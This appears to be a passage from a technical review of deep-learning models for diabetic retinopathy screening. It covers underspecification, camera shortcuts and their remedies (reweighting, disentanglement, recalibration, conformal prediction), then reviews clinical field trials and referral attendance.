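Training starts with random choices, such as the initial values of new weights. Developers who repeat training with different random choices can get models that are equally accurate on ordinary tests but respond differently to unfamiliar images. This is called underspecification, because the training data and procedure do not determine which of many possible rules the model learns.

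Suppose a lesion measure *a* and a colour measure *b* are equal in every training photograph. The rules "score = *a*", "score = *b*" and "score = (*a* + *b*)/2" give identical results on those photographs. If a new camera adds 1 to *b*, the three scores rise by 0, 1 and 0.5, respectively.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in a DR model intended for real use. They trained ten versions on photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random starting point of the final training stage. They tested all ten on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data.

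The AUC varied more between the ten models on the unseen camera than on the ordinary test set. A smaller test set gives noisier AUCs, but D'Amour and colleagues allowed for this and still found a difference (one-sided *p* = 0.007). They also found that two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The experiment covers one unseen camera and a modest number of images, so it shows that models can diverge in this way, but not by how much they usually do.

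D'Amour and colleagues measured the spread between copies more precisely in a larger experiment on everyday photographs. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger one, BiT, pretrained on far more images. They then tested all the copies on images with severe simulated faults. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

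| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.759 (0.001) | 0.862 (0.001) |
| Coarse pixels | 0.197 (0.024) | 0.555 (0.008) |
| Altered contrast | 0.091 (0.008) | 0.462 (0.019) |
| Motion blur | 0.100 (0.007) | 0.515 (0.008) |
| Altered brightness | 0.607 (0.003) | 0.723 (0.002) |

The larger network was much more accurate on the degraded images, but its copies still disagreed far more on most of them than on unaltered images. A copy's accuracy on unaltered images did not reliably predict its accuracy on degraded ones, and doing well on one fault did not reliably predict doing well on another. A developer therefore could not have relied on ordinary test scores to find the most robust copy.

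Results do not always vary much between training runs. The three training runs of the ORDER-DR model had similarly low sensitivity on Messidor-2, so retraining would not have solved that problem.

A test result therefore applies only to the trained weights that were tested. If a developer retrains the model, even with the same code and data, the new version needs its own external and degradation tests. A published result for one model also does not establish how another team's reproduction of it will perform.

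Developers should also train several copies of the model and report how much their results vary under each condition. A few copies may not be enough to reveal an occasional failure. If one training run in ten produces a model that fails on a new camera, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 27% with three copies and 65% with ten. Developers who use the stress tests to choose the best copy should then evaluate it on new patients and, ideally, another unseen camera, because the best of ten results is probably partly luck.

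An outside validator usually receives only one finished model, so they cannot measure this variation. Good results on a new camera are direct evidence about that model on that camera, but weaker evidence about the next unfamiliar camera. The validator should therefore test the exact version a clinic will use on images from the clinic's own equipment.

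## Reducing reliance on shortcuts and adapting to a new setting

How to correct a model depends on which test it failed. If it ranks patients well but its risk estimates are all too high, a developer can recalibrate it without changing the network. If its ranking depends on which camera took the image, recalibration will not help, and the developer has to change the training data or the training method.

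| Fault | Possible remedy | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The camera predicts the outcome in the training data | Reweight the patients or add sites | Less precise training, or a new link between site and outcome |
| The network still uses the camera | Separate camera features from disease features | Loss of real signs of disease |
| A new device changes the images | Retrain a separate image-reading stage, or correct the colour | New manual labels, or loss of useful colour |
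| Risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate | A wait for local outcomes |
| Ranking is poor at the new site | Fine-tune on local images | A new local shortcut |
| Some images are unsuitable | Withhold the answer | Patients without a result |

Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on models that detect disease, so their effect on forecasts is an inference.

### Reweighting patients and adding sites

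Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training patients progressed. As in the earlier invented hospital, camera A photographed 80% of the patients who progressed and 30% of those who did not. The developer can remove this link by multiplying each patient's contribution to the loss by a weight:

weight = P(camera) × P(outcome) / P(camera and outcome)

| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
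| Progressed, camera A | 160 | 0.50 | 80 |
| Progressed, camera B | 40 | 3.00 | 120 |
| Did not progress, camera A | 240 | 1.33 | 320 |
| Did not progress, camera B | 560 | 0.86 | 480 |

Without the weights, 40% of patients imaged with camera A progressed, compared with 7% of those imaged with camera B. With the weights, the rate is 20% for both cameras. Using the camera to predict progression now gives an AUC of 0.5, so learning this rule no longer lowers the loss.

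Reweighting makes training less precise because the 40 progressors on camera B now carry 60% of the weight among progressors. The effective number of progressors, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², falls from 200 to 100. The model may also do slightly worse at the development hospital, where the camera did help predict who progressed.

Oversampling has a similar effect. The developer draws the rare combinations more often during training instead of weighting them. Müller and Berens tested it on OCT scans by applying a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail. In 95% of the training images, the filter and drusen were either both present or both absent. When they reversed this link in the test images, an ordinary network detected drusen with an AUC of 0.74, and one trained with oversampling reached 0.90. In a similar test on chest X-rays, where the patient's sex predicted fluid around the lungs, oversampling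 raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84.

If oversampling makes progression more common in training than in the clinic, the predicted risks will be too high and will need recalibration. Patients who left the study early also complicate balancing because the developer doesn't know their outcome group. One option is to balance baseline grade and age across cameras, since these are recorded for everyone, and then check whether the camera is still linked to progression.

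Reweighting cannot help if the dataset has no images for some combination of source and disease label. In the pooled dataset where image width almost perfectly identified DR, there were hardly any DR photographs from the other sources to weight. In such cases the developer needs new images, and each added site should supply both patients who progress and patients who do not. Müller and Berens cite a COVID-19 X-ray collection that merged several sources but took almost all its positive cases from one of them. They also cite earlier work in which a smaller, carefully chosen dataset gave better results on outside images.

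### Separating the camera from the disease

Disentanglement tries to keep information about an attribute out of the features that a model uses to recognise disease. The network divides its embedding into two parts, *z*₁ and *z*₂. One classifier predicts the disease from *z*₁, another predicts the camera from *z*₂, and training adds a penalty if the two parts are related:

Loss = disease error + camera error + λ × dependence(*z*₁, *z*₂)

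The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distance correlation is one measure of dependence, and it compares the distances between images in the two parts. Its value is high if images that are far apart in *z*₁ also tend to be far apart in *z*₂. It is zero only if the two parts are independent, so it also detects curved relationships that an ordinary correlation can miss.

Müller and colleagues applied this penalty to the network that had mixed camera information into its age features. The camera became harder to identify from the age features, which still predicted age. They normally set λ to 0.5, and at 2 or more the age features became almost useless. The penalty removed less camera information with batches of 64 images or fewer than with larger batches. In their image-generating model, photographs of Indian patients and photographs from one Canon camera still clustered together in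 the ethnicity features. All the photographs showed healthy eyes, so the study cannot show whether signs of disease would survive the separation.

Müller and Berens' 2026 benchmark tests disease detection. The table gives the AUCs when the link seen in training is reversed, and how often a simple classifier could identify the OCT filter from the disease features (chance is 50%). The last column gives the training time for the OCT networks.

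| Method | AUC, drusen | AUC, fluid around lungs | Filter identified | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.74 | 0.46 | 84% | 5 |
| Oversampling | 0.90 | 0.84 | 80% | 6 |
| Distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.49 | 77% | 11 |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.98 | 0.85 | 55% | 10 |
| Mutual information | 0.97 | 0.85 | 53% | 76 |

Mutual information is another measure of dependence, and a second network estimates it during training. This method worked well without oversampling but took much longer. On the X-rays, oversampling alone did about as well as the best combinations.

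Distance correlation probably needs oversampling because its penalty otherwise conflicts with learning accurate features. If drusen and the filter occur together in 95% of images, features that represent both accurately must also be related, so the penalty pushes the network toward representing one of them poorly. Oversampling first weakens the link in the data. The network trained with oversampling performed much better when the link was reversed, even though a classifier could still identify the filter from the network's disease features 80% of the time.

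The benefit depended on the strength of the link. For drusen, the methods helped only when about 90% or more of the filtered training images showed the disease. For the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A developer whose data contain only a weak link between camera and progression may therefore gain little.

These AUCs may be too high. The OCT images came from version 2 of Kermany's dataset, in which most of the released test images come from patients who are also in the training set. If Müller and Berens kept that overlap, it would probably have raised every method's AUC, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the AUCs themselves. They also removed only one known shortcut, and they note that a network that can't use one shortcut may use another.

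### Mixed results on handheld photographs

Results with real patient attributes are less encouraging. Fernandes, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement and Assessment of Shortcuts in Ophthalmological Retinal Imaging Exams*, used mBRSET, a Brazilian dataset of 5,164 handheld-camera photographs from 1,291 patients. They trained three networks to detect referable DR, then built a version of each that separated one attribute from the disease features, using a different attribute for each network.

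| Network | Attribute separated | AUC for predicting the attribute | AUC for DR, before | AUC for DR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | Age, over 50 or not | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| DINOv2 | Sex | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Swin V2 | Health insurance | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The abstract describes these changes as a gain of 2% and losses of 7% and 3%. Both the attribute and the network differed between comparisons, so the table can't show which networks suit disentanglement. DINOv2 could barely identify sex, and Swin V2 predicted insurance worse than chance, so there was probably little information for the method to remove. The new versions also had an extra component that reconstructed the photograph, which could have changed the AUC by itself. A control with the same design but no separation penalty would show how much of each change came from removing the attribute.

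Separating age narrowed ConvNeXt V2's AUC gap between age groups from 4 points to 1. Its gap between insured and uninsured patients widened from 3 points to 21, but only 39 of the 498 test photographs came from insured patients. If referable DR were as common in those 39 as in the whole test set (17%), about seven would show it, too few to measure a gap reliably.

### When to remove age

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt V2 may have relied on age, which would explain why its AUC fell to 0.87. Another possibility is that removing age also removed signs of disease, because features independent of age cannot accurately represent a sign that becomes more common with age.

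For example, suppose that 10% of a clinic's 60-year-olds and 30% of its 80-year-olds have large drusen. A yes-or-no feature that is independent of age must flag the same share of both groups. If that share is 20%, the feature will miss at least a third of the 80-year-olds with large drusen and wrongly flag at least 10% of all the 60-year-olds. A milder penalty would require independence from age only among patients with the same baseline grade and outcome, which would let the feature record drusen.

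Removing age can still be right, depending on the model's task. A clinician who combines a progression score with the patient's age will count age twice if the score already includes it. The developer could then remove age from the image features and enter the recorded age separately. Removal may also be worthwhile if a dataset exaggerates the effect of age, but reweighting by age should be tried first because it doesn't require the network to discard every feature related to age.

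### A separate stage for each scanner

A developer can also keep the raw image away from the network that makes the diagnosis. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for OCT scans from patients referred to Moorfields Eye Hospital. The first network segments the scan by labelling each point as one of 15 classes of tissue, disease feature or image artefact. The second network receives only the resulting map and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

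The segmentation network learned from 877 scans, with the tissues outlined by people on about three of the 128 slices in each. The second network learned from the tissue maps of 14,884 scans with known diagnoses. On 997 new patients scanned with the original make of device, the system made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists working from the scans alone. A single network that went straight from scan to referral was also wrong in 5.5% of cases, so an ordinary internal test would have shown no advantage for the two-stage design.

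Using two separate networks makes it easier to adapt the model to another scanner. De Fauw and colleagues chose one from a different manufacturer whose images looked very different. Only the segmentation network had to learn how each tissue appears on the new device, and the second network kept what it had learned about disease. They report that referral accuracy held up on the new scanner, but the test set had only 116 patients. Six wrong referrals in a group that size would give an error rate of 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

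This design also limits what the segmentation network can learn from retraining. Its labels are tissue outlines, so it cannot directly learn that one scanner's patients tend to need urgent treatment. Its maps can still contain information about the patient, as Coyner and colleagues found when networks identified race from vessel maps. The second network also cannot use any sign that the 15 classes leave out. This could matter more for forecasting than for diagnosis, because doctors know less about which early signs predict progression.

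### Correcting the colour of the images

If a new camera changes only the colour, the clinic may be able to correct the images before the model receives them. For example, if the camera multiplies every red value by 1.2, dividing the red values by 1.2 restores the original colours and preserves the differences between patients. Giving every photograph the same average red instead would also remove part of the difference between a healthy eye and one with a large haemorrhage.

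Abinash and Krishnamoorthy tried colour correction after their model had failed to identify any external DR images. In the final comparison, it raised accuracy on all 3,907 external images from 0.8725 to 0.8741, which is only about six more correct answers. Both figures used test-time augmentation, in which the model averages its predictions over six altered copies of each image. This averaging helped more than colour correction did, but it made each prediction take about five times as long.

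The researchers chose the correction after seeing the model fail on these same images, so they treat the uncorrected result as the main one and the corrected result as exploratory. For the same reason, a clinic should choose its correction on one set of local images and test it on another. The correction also slightly lowered performance on the development images, which suggests that it removed some useful colour information.

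### Recalibrating the risks

If a model ranks local patients well but its risks are too high, the simplest correction adds the same number, *a*, to every patient's log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + *a*

Suppose a model predicts an average two-year risk of 10% for 1,000 patients, but only 50 (5%) progress. The value of *a* that brings the average prediction down to 5% depends on how the predicted risks are spread. For the three invented groups below, *a* is −0.79, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.45.

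| Group | Patients | Original risk | New risk | Expected cases after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 4% | 1.8% | 9 |
| Middle | 400 | 12% | 5.8% | 23 |
| High | 100 | 32% | 17.5% | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 5.0% | 50 |

The correction doesn't change the order of the patients by predicted risk, so the AUC and C-index stay the same, but it does change how many patients are above a fixed risk threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the clinic would flag 500 patients before the correction and 100 after it. To still flag the same 500 patients, it would have to lower the threshold to about 4.8%.

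The shift also leaves the calibration slope unchanged. If high risks are too high and low risks too low, as in Haider and colleagues' Sunderland test, the developer also has to multiply the log-odds by a number *b*:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

A model can also be underconfident. On its internal test images, Abinash and Krishnamoorthy's network gave its chosen answer an average probability of 65% but was right 94% of the time. They suggest temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Here, a constant below 1 would raise the probability of the chosen answer.

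Recalibration needs enough local outcomes. With 50 cases among 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3.8% to 6.5%. With 5 cases among 100 patients, it is 2.2% to 11.2%, so the original average of 10% could have been right. Recalibrating a two-year forecast also requires two years of follow-up, unless the clinic has old photographs with known outcomes.

Shifting every patient's log-odds by the same amount can correct the average prediction but hide a fault that affects only some patients. Suppose half the patients are photographed on each of two cameras and the disease progresses in 5% of each group, but the model predicts 15% for everyone on camera A and 5% for everyone on camera B. Shifting the log-odds to bring the average prediction down from 10% to 5% gives 7.6% on camera A and 2.4% on camera B, so the model now underestimates risk on camera B, where it was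 correct before. The validator should check calibration on each camera before and after the change.

### Fine-tuning on local images

Unlike recalibration, fine-tuning can improve a poor ranking because it continues training the network on images from the new site. However, the network can also learn the new site's shortcuts from those images.

For example, a hospital might have 500 local patients with known outcomes, of whom 50 progressed. If the retina clinic's camera photographed 45 of those 50 but only 90 of the other 450, predicting progression for everyone photographed with that camera would have a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of 0.85. That AUC could easily exceed what a model would achieve from the faint signs of progression alone. A model that learned this shortcut during fine-tuning would look much better when tested on a random split of the same patients,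 but its advantage could disappear when the hospital moved the camera to another department.

Developers should tabulate camera and clinic against outcome before fine-tuning, and reweight the patients if necessary. Refitting only the last layer limits the new features the model can learn, but that layer can still put more weight on camera information already in the embedding. The test set should include patients seen after those in the training set and, if possible, images from a camera not used for the local training images. Performance should also improve within each camera, because a gain only in the pooled AUC would suggest a shortcut.

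Fine-tuning can also make the network worse on images from its original setting, so a developer who plans to use one model everywhere has to repeat the earlier tests. The fine-tuned model needs its own validation in any case, and changing a marketed model may require a regulator's approval.

### Withholding an answer

Some images remain unsuitable after these corrections. An image-quality gate rejects photographs that are too blurred, dark or badly framed, and prompts the photographer to take another. This can raise the model's accuracy on the accepted images, but patients whose photographs are rejected still need care. If a gate rejected the inadequate photographs in *From Canon to Nikon*, the share of patients without a result would be about twice as large for Nikon as for Canon, unless a second attempt succeeded.

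A photograph can also be sharp but unlike anything in the training data. One way to detect this is to measure how far its embedding lies from those of the training images, and to withhold the prediction if the distance exceeds that of 99% of familiar validation images. This threshold rejects about 1% of familiar images. The check can also reject images that differ in harmless ways and miss important changes, such as a new treatment that makes the forecasts wrong without changing the baseline photographs.

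Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and aims to include the right answer at a chosen rate. For DR grades and a target of 90%, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Take *n* labelled images from outside the training set, and score each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true grade.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
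3. For a new image, include every grade whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 366 images, the cut-off is the 331st score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every grade with a probability of at least 0.2. A photograph with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 for grades 0 to 4 would receive the set {2, 3}, and the clinic could refer the photograph to a human grader.

The 90% guarantee requires the new image and the labelled ones to be exchangeable (roughly, drawn from the same distribution). The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the labelled images' scores. The guarantee holds on average over all patients, not for each grade separately.

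In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) trained networks and set the cut-offs on APTOS, then tested them unchanged on 455 photographs from another Indian dataset, IDRiD. The table shows how often one network's prediction sets included the true grade. The target was 90%.

| Method | APTOS | IDRiD | IDRiD, severe DR only | Average grades per set, IDRiD |
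|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version (LAC) | 0.905 | 0.657 | 0.302 | 1.39 |
| Adaptive sets (APS) | 0.928 | 0.710 | 0.431 | 1.65 |
| Adjacent grades only | 0.940 | 0.766 | 0.710 | 1.87 |

All three methods met the target on APTOS but missed it on IDRiD. The failure was worst for severe DR (grade 3), which made up about 5% of the APTOS training images but 18% of IDRiD. The change in case mix could therefore explain part of the overall fall, as could the different camera.

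The third method starts with the most probable grade and adds neighbouring grades one at a time, so it never skips a grade. A set that runs from moderate to proliferative disease must include severe disease, which helps explain the improvement for grade 3. The method did not help with proliferative DR, which is at the end of the scale. In a separate test on Messidor-2 with another type of network, its sets included the true grade only 68% of the time, compared with 63% for adaptive sets.

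Larger sets can raise these figures, but they give a clinician less information, and a set of all five grades would give none. With a different network and a target of 95%, the third method included the true grade for 94.5% of severe cases in IDRiD, but its sets contained an average of three grades.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that restricting the sets to adjacent grades reduces the problem but doesn't restore the guarantee. A clinic could restore the guarantee for its current patients by setting the cut-off on a random sample of its own labelled images. To guarantee 90% coverage within each grade, it would need a separate cut-off for each grade. Each cut-off requires at least nine images of that grade, so if 5% of patients have severe DR, the clinic would need about 180 images to find nine. With only nine images, the cut-off would be the highest of their scores, so the sets could be very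 large.

Separate cut-offs matter even more for forecasts of rare outcomes. If 5% of patients progress within two years, a model that always predicts "stable" is right 95% of the time and meets a 90% coverage target, but it misses everyone who progresses. The developer should set and report coverage separately for patients who progress and those who do not, using a method that accounts for censoring.

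## Trials and field studies in clinics

Stored datasets often contain only photographs that someone judged good enough to keep, and they rarely record what happens to patients when software gives no result. A study in a working clinic can also show how well staff use the camera, whether the room is dark enough, whether patients attend after a referral and whether they then receive treatment. Nearly all such studies have tested models that detect diabetic retinopathy. Models that predict progression would use the same cameras and staff, so they would face the same practical problems, but the accuracy figures for detection do not apply to them.

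### From rejected photographs to a prospective test in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had done well on stored photographs, but an AUC from stored images does not measure the problems that arose when Thai clinics used the system. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of these clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Some clinics had no room that staff could darken, which made good photographs harder to take, and slow internet connections delayed results. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a burdensome trip to a hospital.

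Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the system prospectively on 7,651 people in Thailand's national screening programme. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the system's sensitivity for sight-threatening DR in that study as 91.4% and its specificity as 95.4%. Retina specialists reading the same patients' photographs had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. The system could therefore match specialists' accuracy in ordinary clinics. The Thai study did not randomise patients, so it could not show whether using the software prevented vision loss.

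### Counting patients without a usable photograph

A study can make a system look more sensitive by leaving out photographs that the system could not grade. Suppose that 100 patients have referable diabetic retinopathy, and the system cannot grade the photographs of 10 of them. If it flags 81 of the other 90, its sensitivity is 90% when the study leaves out the ungradable photographs, but 81% when the study counts those 10 patients as missed.

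| Patients with ungradable photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 81/90 = 90% | 729/810 = 90% |
| Included, but not referred | 81/100 = 81% | 819/900 = 91% |
| Included, and all referred | 91/100 = 91% | 729/900 = 81% |

If *g* is the share of diseased patients with gradable photographs, *s* the sensitivity among them and *r* the share of the remaining diseased patients whom the clinic refers, then:

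Sensitivity for all patients = *g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

Referring everyone without a usable photograph protects patients but more than doubles the number of healthy people referred, from 81 to 171. A study should therefore report what the clinic did with these patients and include them in both measures. *Advancing healthcare with artificial intelligence*, a Brazilian study of stored photographs, started with 5,308 people but dropped 718 after a quality check, so its accuracy figures cover only the remaining 86%.

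Google's system had screened about 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, India. Brant and colleagues (2025), who included staff of Google and of the hospital group that used the system, took random samples roughly every quarter from 45 sites, and ophthalmologists graded the 4,537 photographs. Among gradable photographs only, the system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative diabetic retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. The software classed 20.9% of all the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. It classed 32.5% of photographs of people over 60 as ungradable, more than twice the share for younger people.

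All 146 patients in the sample with severe or proliferative DR qualified for referral. The clinics referred anyone with an ungradable eye or moderate DR, and the software had labelled the four severe cases it understaged as moderate. Four errors at a sensitivity of 97.0% imply that the software graded about 133 of the 146 patients and gave no grade to about a dozen. If the clinics had sent those ungraded patients home, the share of the 146 referred would have fallen from 100% to about 91%.

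Zero misses in 146 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, so the 100% figure is uncertain. The sample included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. For sight-threatening disease more broadly, 3.7% of cases went unreferred, all of them macular oedema.

A quality check can also be too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes another system installed at a community health centre in Punjab. The researchers sealed the windows of the camera room and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes to widen their pupils. Human graders still judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataract. The software rejected only four eyes, so it gave a result for at least 46 of the eyes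 that the graders judged ungradable.

Staff experience affected the results too. Agreement between the software and the graders on image quality rose from 0 in February to 0.74 in June, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Duggal and colleagues think it improved because the optometrist took better photographs after learning to use the camera. The same software would have looked much worse in a study that covered only the first month.

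### Several products on the same patients

Separate studies of different products are hard to compare because their patients, cameras and outcomes differ. Lee and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences by running seven algorithms on photographs of the same American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, according to Duggal and colleagues. Because the patients were the same, that range has to come from the algorithms and their thresholds.

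Duggal and colleagues found an even wider range in specificity when they tested three products on 250 patients before choosing one. Graders found DR in about 27% of the gradable eyes, but one product flagged 89% of all eyes. The product they chose had the highest specificity, 96%, but a sensitivity of only 68%. Its developer then spent four months modifying it before the Punjab installation.

The paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for any DR after installation. These two figures appear to be swapped. The software flagged only 124 eyes, while the graders found DR in 189, so the sensitivity cannot have exceeded 66%. Sensitivity for macular oedema was 26.5%, a serious weakness in a system meant to protect sight.

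The largest independent comparison comes from the English screening programme. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports results for systems from eight of the 25 companies invited, covering 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The companies had no access to the human grades and had not trained their systems on these images. Public and charitable bodies paid for the study. The researchers counted an ungradable image or a technical failure as a positive result, because a person would have to review it. This can raise both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, as in the last row of the invented example.

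| Measure | Lowest of eight systems | Highest of eight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, referable DR | 83.7% | 98.7% |
| Sensitivity, proliferative DR | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Sensitivity, milder DR with referable maculopathy | 79.5% | 98.3% |
| False positives among people with no DR | 4.3% | 61.4% |

The software is proposed for triage, with human graders looking only at the patients it flags. Among 1,000 people without DR, one system would send 43 to a human grader and another would send 614. Part of this difference may reflect the choice of threshold. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* found a similar difference between two products tested on the same patients, one of which favoured avoiding missed cases while the other balanced them against false alarms. A buyer who compared products by sensitivity alone could choose the one that saves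 graders the least work.

The programme in north-east London serves large White, Black and South Asian populations, which makes it unusually well suited to a comparison by ethnicity. Rudnicka and colleagues planned their study to include about 200,000 visits, the number needed to estimate sensitivity for proliferative DR with similar precision in all three groups. Few other studies allow this kind of comparison. Chen and colleagues reviewed 37 prospective studies of AI in ophthalmology and found that only nine reported race or ethnicity.

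For moderate-to-severe and proliferative DR, each system's sensitivity was largely consistent across groups defined by ethnicity, age, sex and deprivation, but it varied more for milder DR with maculopathy. Differences between groups in a single system's false-positive rate ranged from 0.5 to 44 percentage points. The conclusion that performance was equitable therefore holds for detecting advanced disease, but not for false positives. In triage, a false positive mainly takes up a grader's time. If the same software referred patients directly, some groups would make many more unnecessary hospital visits than others.

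The reference standard makes the human graders look more accurate than they are, as Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge. A second grader checks every photograph in which the first grader sees DR, but only 10% of those in which the first grader sees none, so the reference standard repeats most of the first graders' misses. A system that correctly finds disease the first grader missed may therefore be recorded as giving a false positive. The systems also ran on stored photographs of dilated eyes, so the study did not test how staff would respond to the results or whether patients would attend a referral.

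### The AEYE-DS trials

An autonomous system gives a result without a clinician reading the photograph. AEYE-DS, which US regulators have cleared, is a recent example. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials in people with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. Operators new to retinal imaging took one photograph of each eye. If the software rejected a photograph, they could make up to three attempts, then dilate the pupils and make up to three more.

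Three readers at an independent reading centre set the reference standard by majority vote. Without knowing the software's results, they graded four dilated wide-field stereo photographs of each eye, as well as OCT scans. This standard is stronger than grading the single photograph that the software received, because it can reveal disease outside the frame or swelling that is not visible in a flat photograph.

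| Trial and camera | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | Usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1, desktop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) | 99% |
| AEYE-2, handheld | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) | 99% |
| AEYE-3, handheld | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) | 99% |

The confidence intervals for sensitivity are wide because few participants had the disease. In AEYE-1, the published percentages correspond to 53 detected cases out of 57. The paper's title refers to "over 1,200 patients", but all 317 participants in AEYE-2 had also been in AEYE-1, so the trials involved fewer than 900 different people.

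The 99% rate of usable results also depends on the procedure and on who was counted. About 10% to 12% of participants needed eye drops, which many primary care clinics cannot give. In AEYE-1, the percentage and its confidence interval match 462 usable results from 466 people, but the baseline table lists 517. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that a small number of patients could not be screened. If some of the other 51 are missing from the count because nobody could photograph them, the share with a usable result was lower than 99%.

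The developer, AEYE Health, sponsored the work, as stated in the company's protocol, *Pivotal Prospective Clinical Trial to Demonstrate the Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS* (2021). The registry entry for the company's later trial, *Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS Software Device for Automated Detection*, lists the funder as industry. The company's chief executive is the paper's first author. The independent reading centre limits the company's possible influence on the grades, but not on the choice of participants or analyses. The company was not among the 25 that Rudnicka and colleagues invited, so their study provides no independent check.

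A study in an Israeli endocrinology clinic was closer to routine use. In *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening*, Gil, Arad and colleagues (2026) used a newer desktop camera and obtained AEYE-DS results for 245 of 256 patients (95.7%) without eye drops. According to a press release from AEYE Health (2026), which collaborated on the study, one novice took the photographs after an hour's training.

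Other clinics have done less well with other equipment. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports a conference talk about AI cameras in 20 clinics of a Massachusetts hospital network, where 72% of just over 4,000 examinations produced a photograph good enough for a result. The talk has not been peer reviewed, and the products and patients differ, so the gap between 72% and 96% is weak evidence of which software is better. But because rates can differ this much, a clinic should measure its own before relying on a developer's.

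### From a positive result to treatment

In the Israeli study, 76 patients tested positive, but only 34 had a confirmatory examination at the hospital's retina clinic. Four of those 34 needed injections or laser treatment. If the other 42 had the same risk, about five of them also needed treatment. Some of the 42 may have seen an eye doctor elsewhere, but Gil and colleagues did not record this. They also did not report a sensitivity. In its press release, the company highlights the 95.7% but leaves out how many positive patients the hospital examined.

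Attendance was worse in Punjab. Of 64 patients referred, nine are known to have sought an examination, and five of them went to facilities without an eye service. The researchers reached only 28 patients by telephone, so the true number may be higher. The most common reason for not attending was the harvest.

Low attendance can cancel out the benefit of high accuracy. In the invented example, the clinic referred 91 of 100 diseased patients when it also referred those without a usable photograph. If 45% attended, as in the Israeli clinic, 41 would see a specialist. If 14% attended, as in Punjab, only 13 would. Raising the model's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would add two patients at 45% attendance and fewer than one at 14%. A modest improvement in attendance would add far more.

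Attendance does not by itself improve sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, notes that most of the evidence on AI screening comes from studies of diagnostic accuracy rather than trials that measure patient outcomes. The case for screening itself is much stronger, because treatment for advanced DR greatly reduces the risk of blindness. Software that finds advanced DR in more people should therefore help, provided they are treated.

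### Forecasts and the time between screenings

No comparable argument supports a progression model. A forecast can prevent harm only if it changes a decision, so a trial has to specify that decision first. For AMD, the decision could be how often to examine the other eye of a patient who has wet AMD in one eye. For DR, the most developed proposal is to use predicted risk to set the time until the next screening.

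England already does this with a simple rule that, since October 2023, has let people with no DR at two consecutive screenings wait two years for the next one instead of one. *A simple score-based strategy to improve equity* simulated this rule using records from a time when everyone had annual screening. People of some ethnicities had a higher risk of a delayed diagnosis of sight-threatening DR, because future risk after two clear screenings differed between groups. A score that included more information about each patient reduced the inequality in the simulation. An image model could in principle also reduce it, or make it worse if the model's calibration differed between groups.

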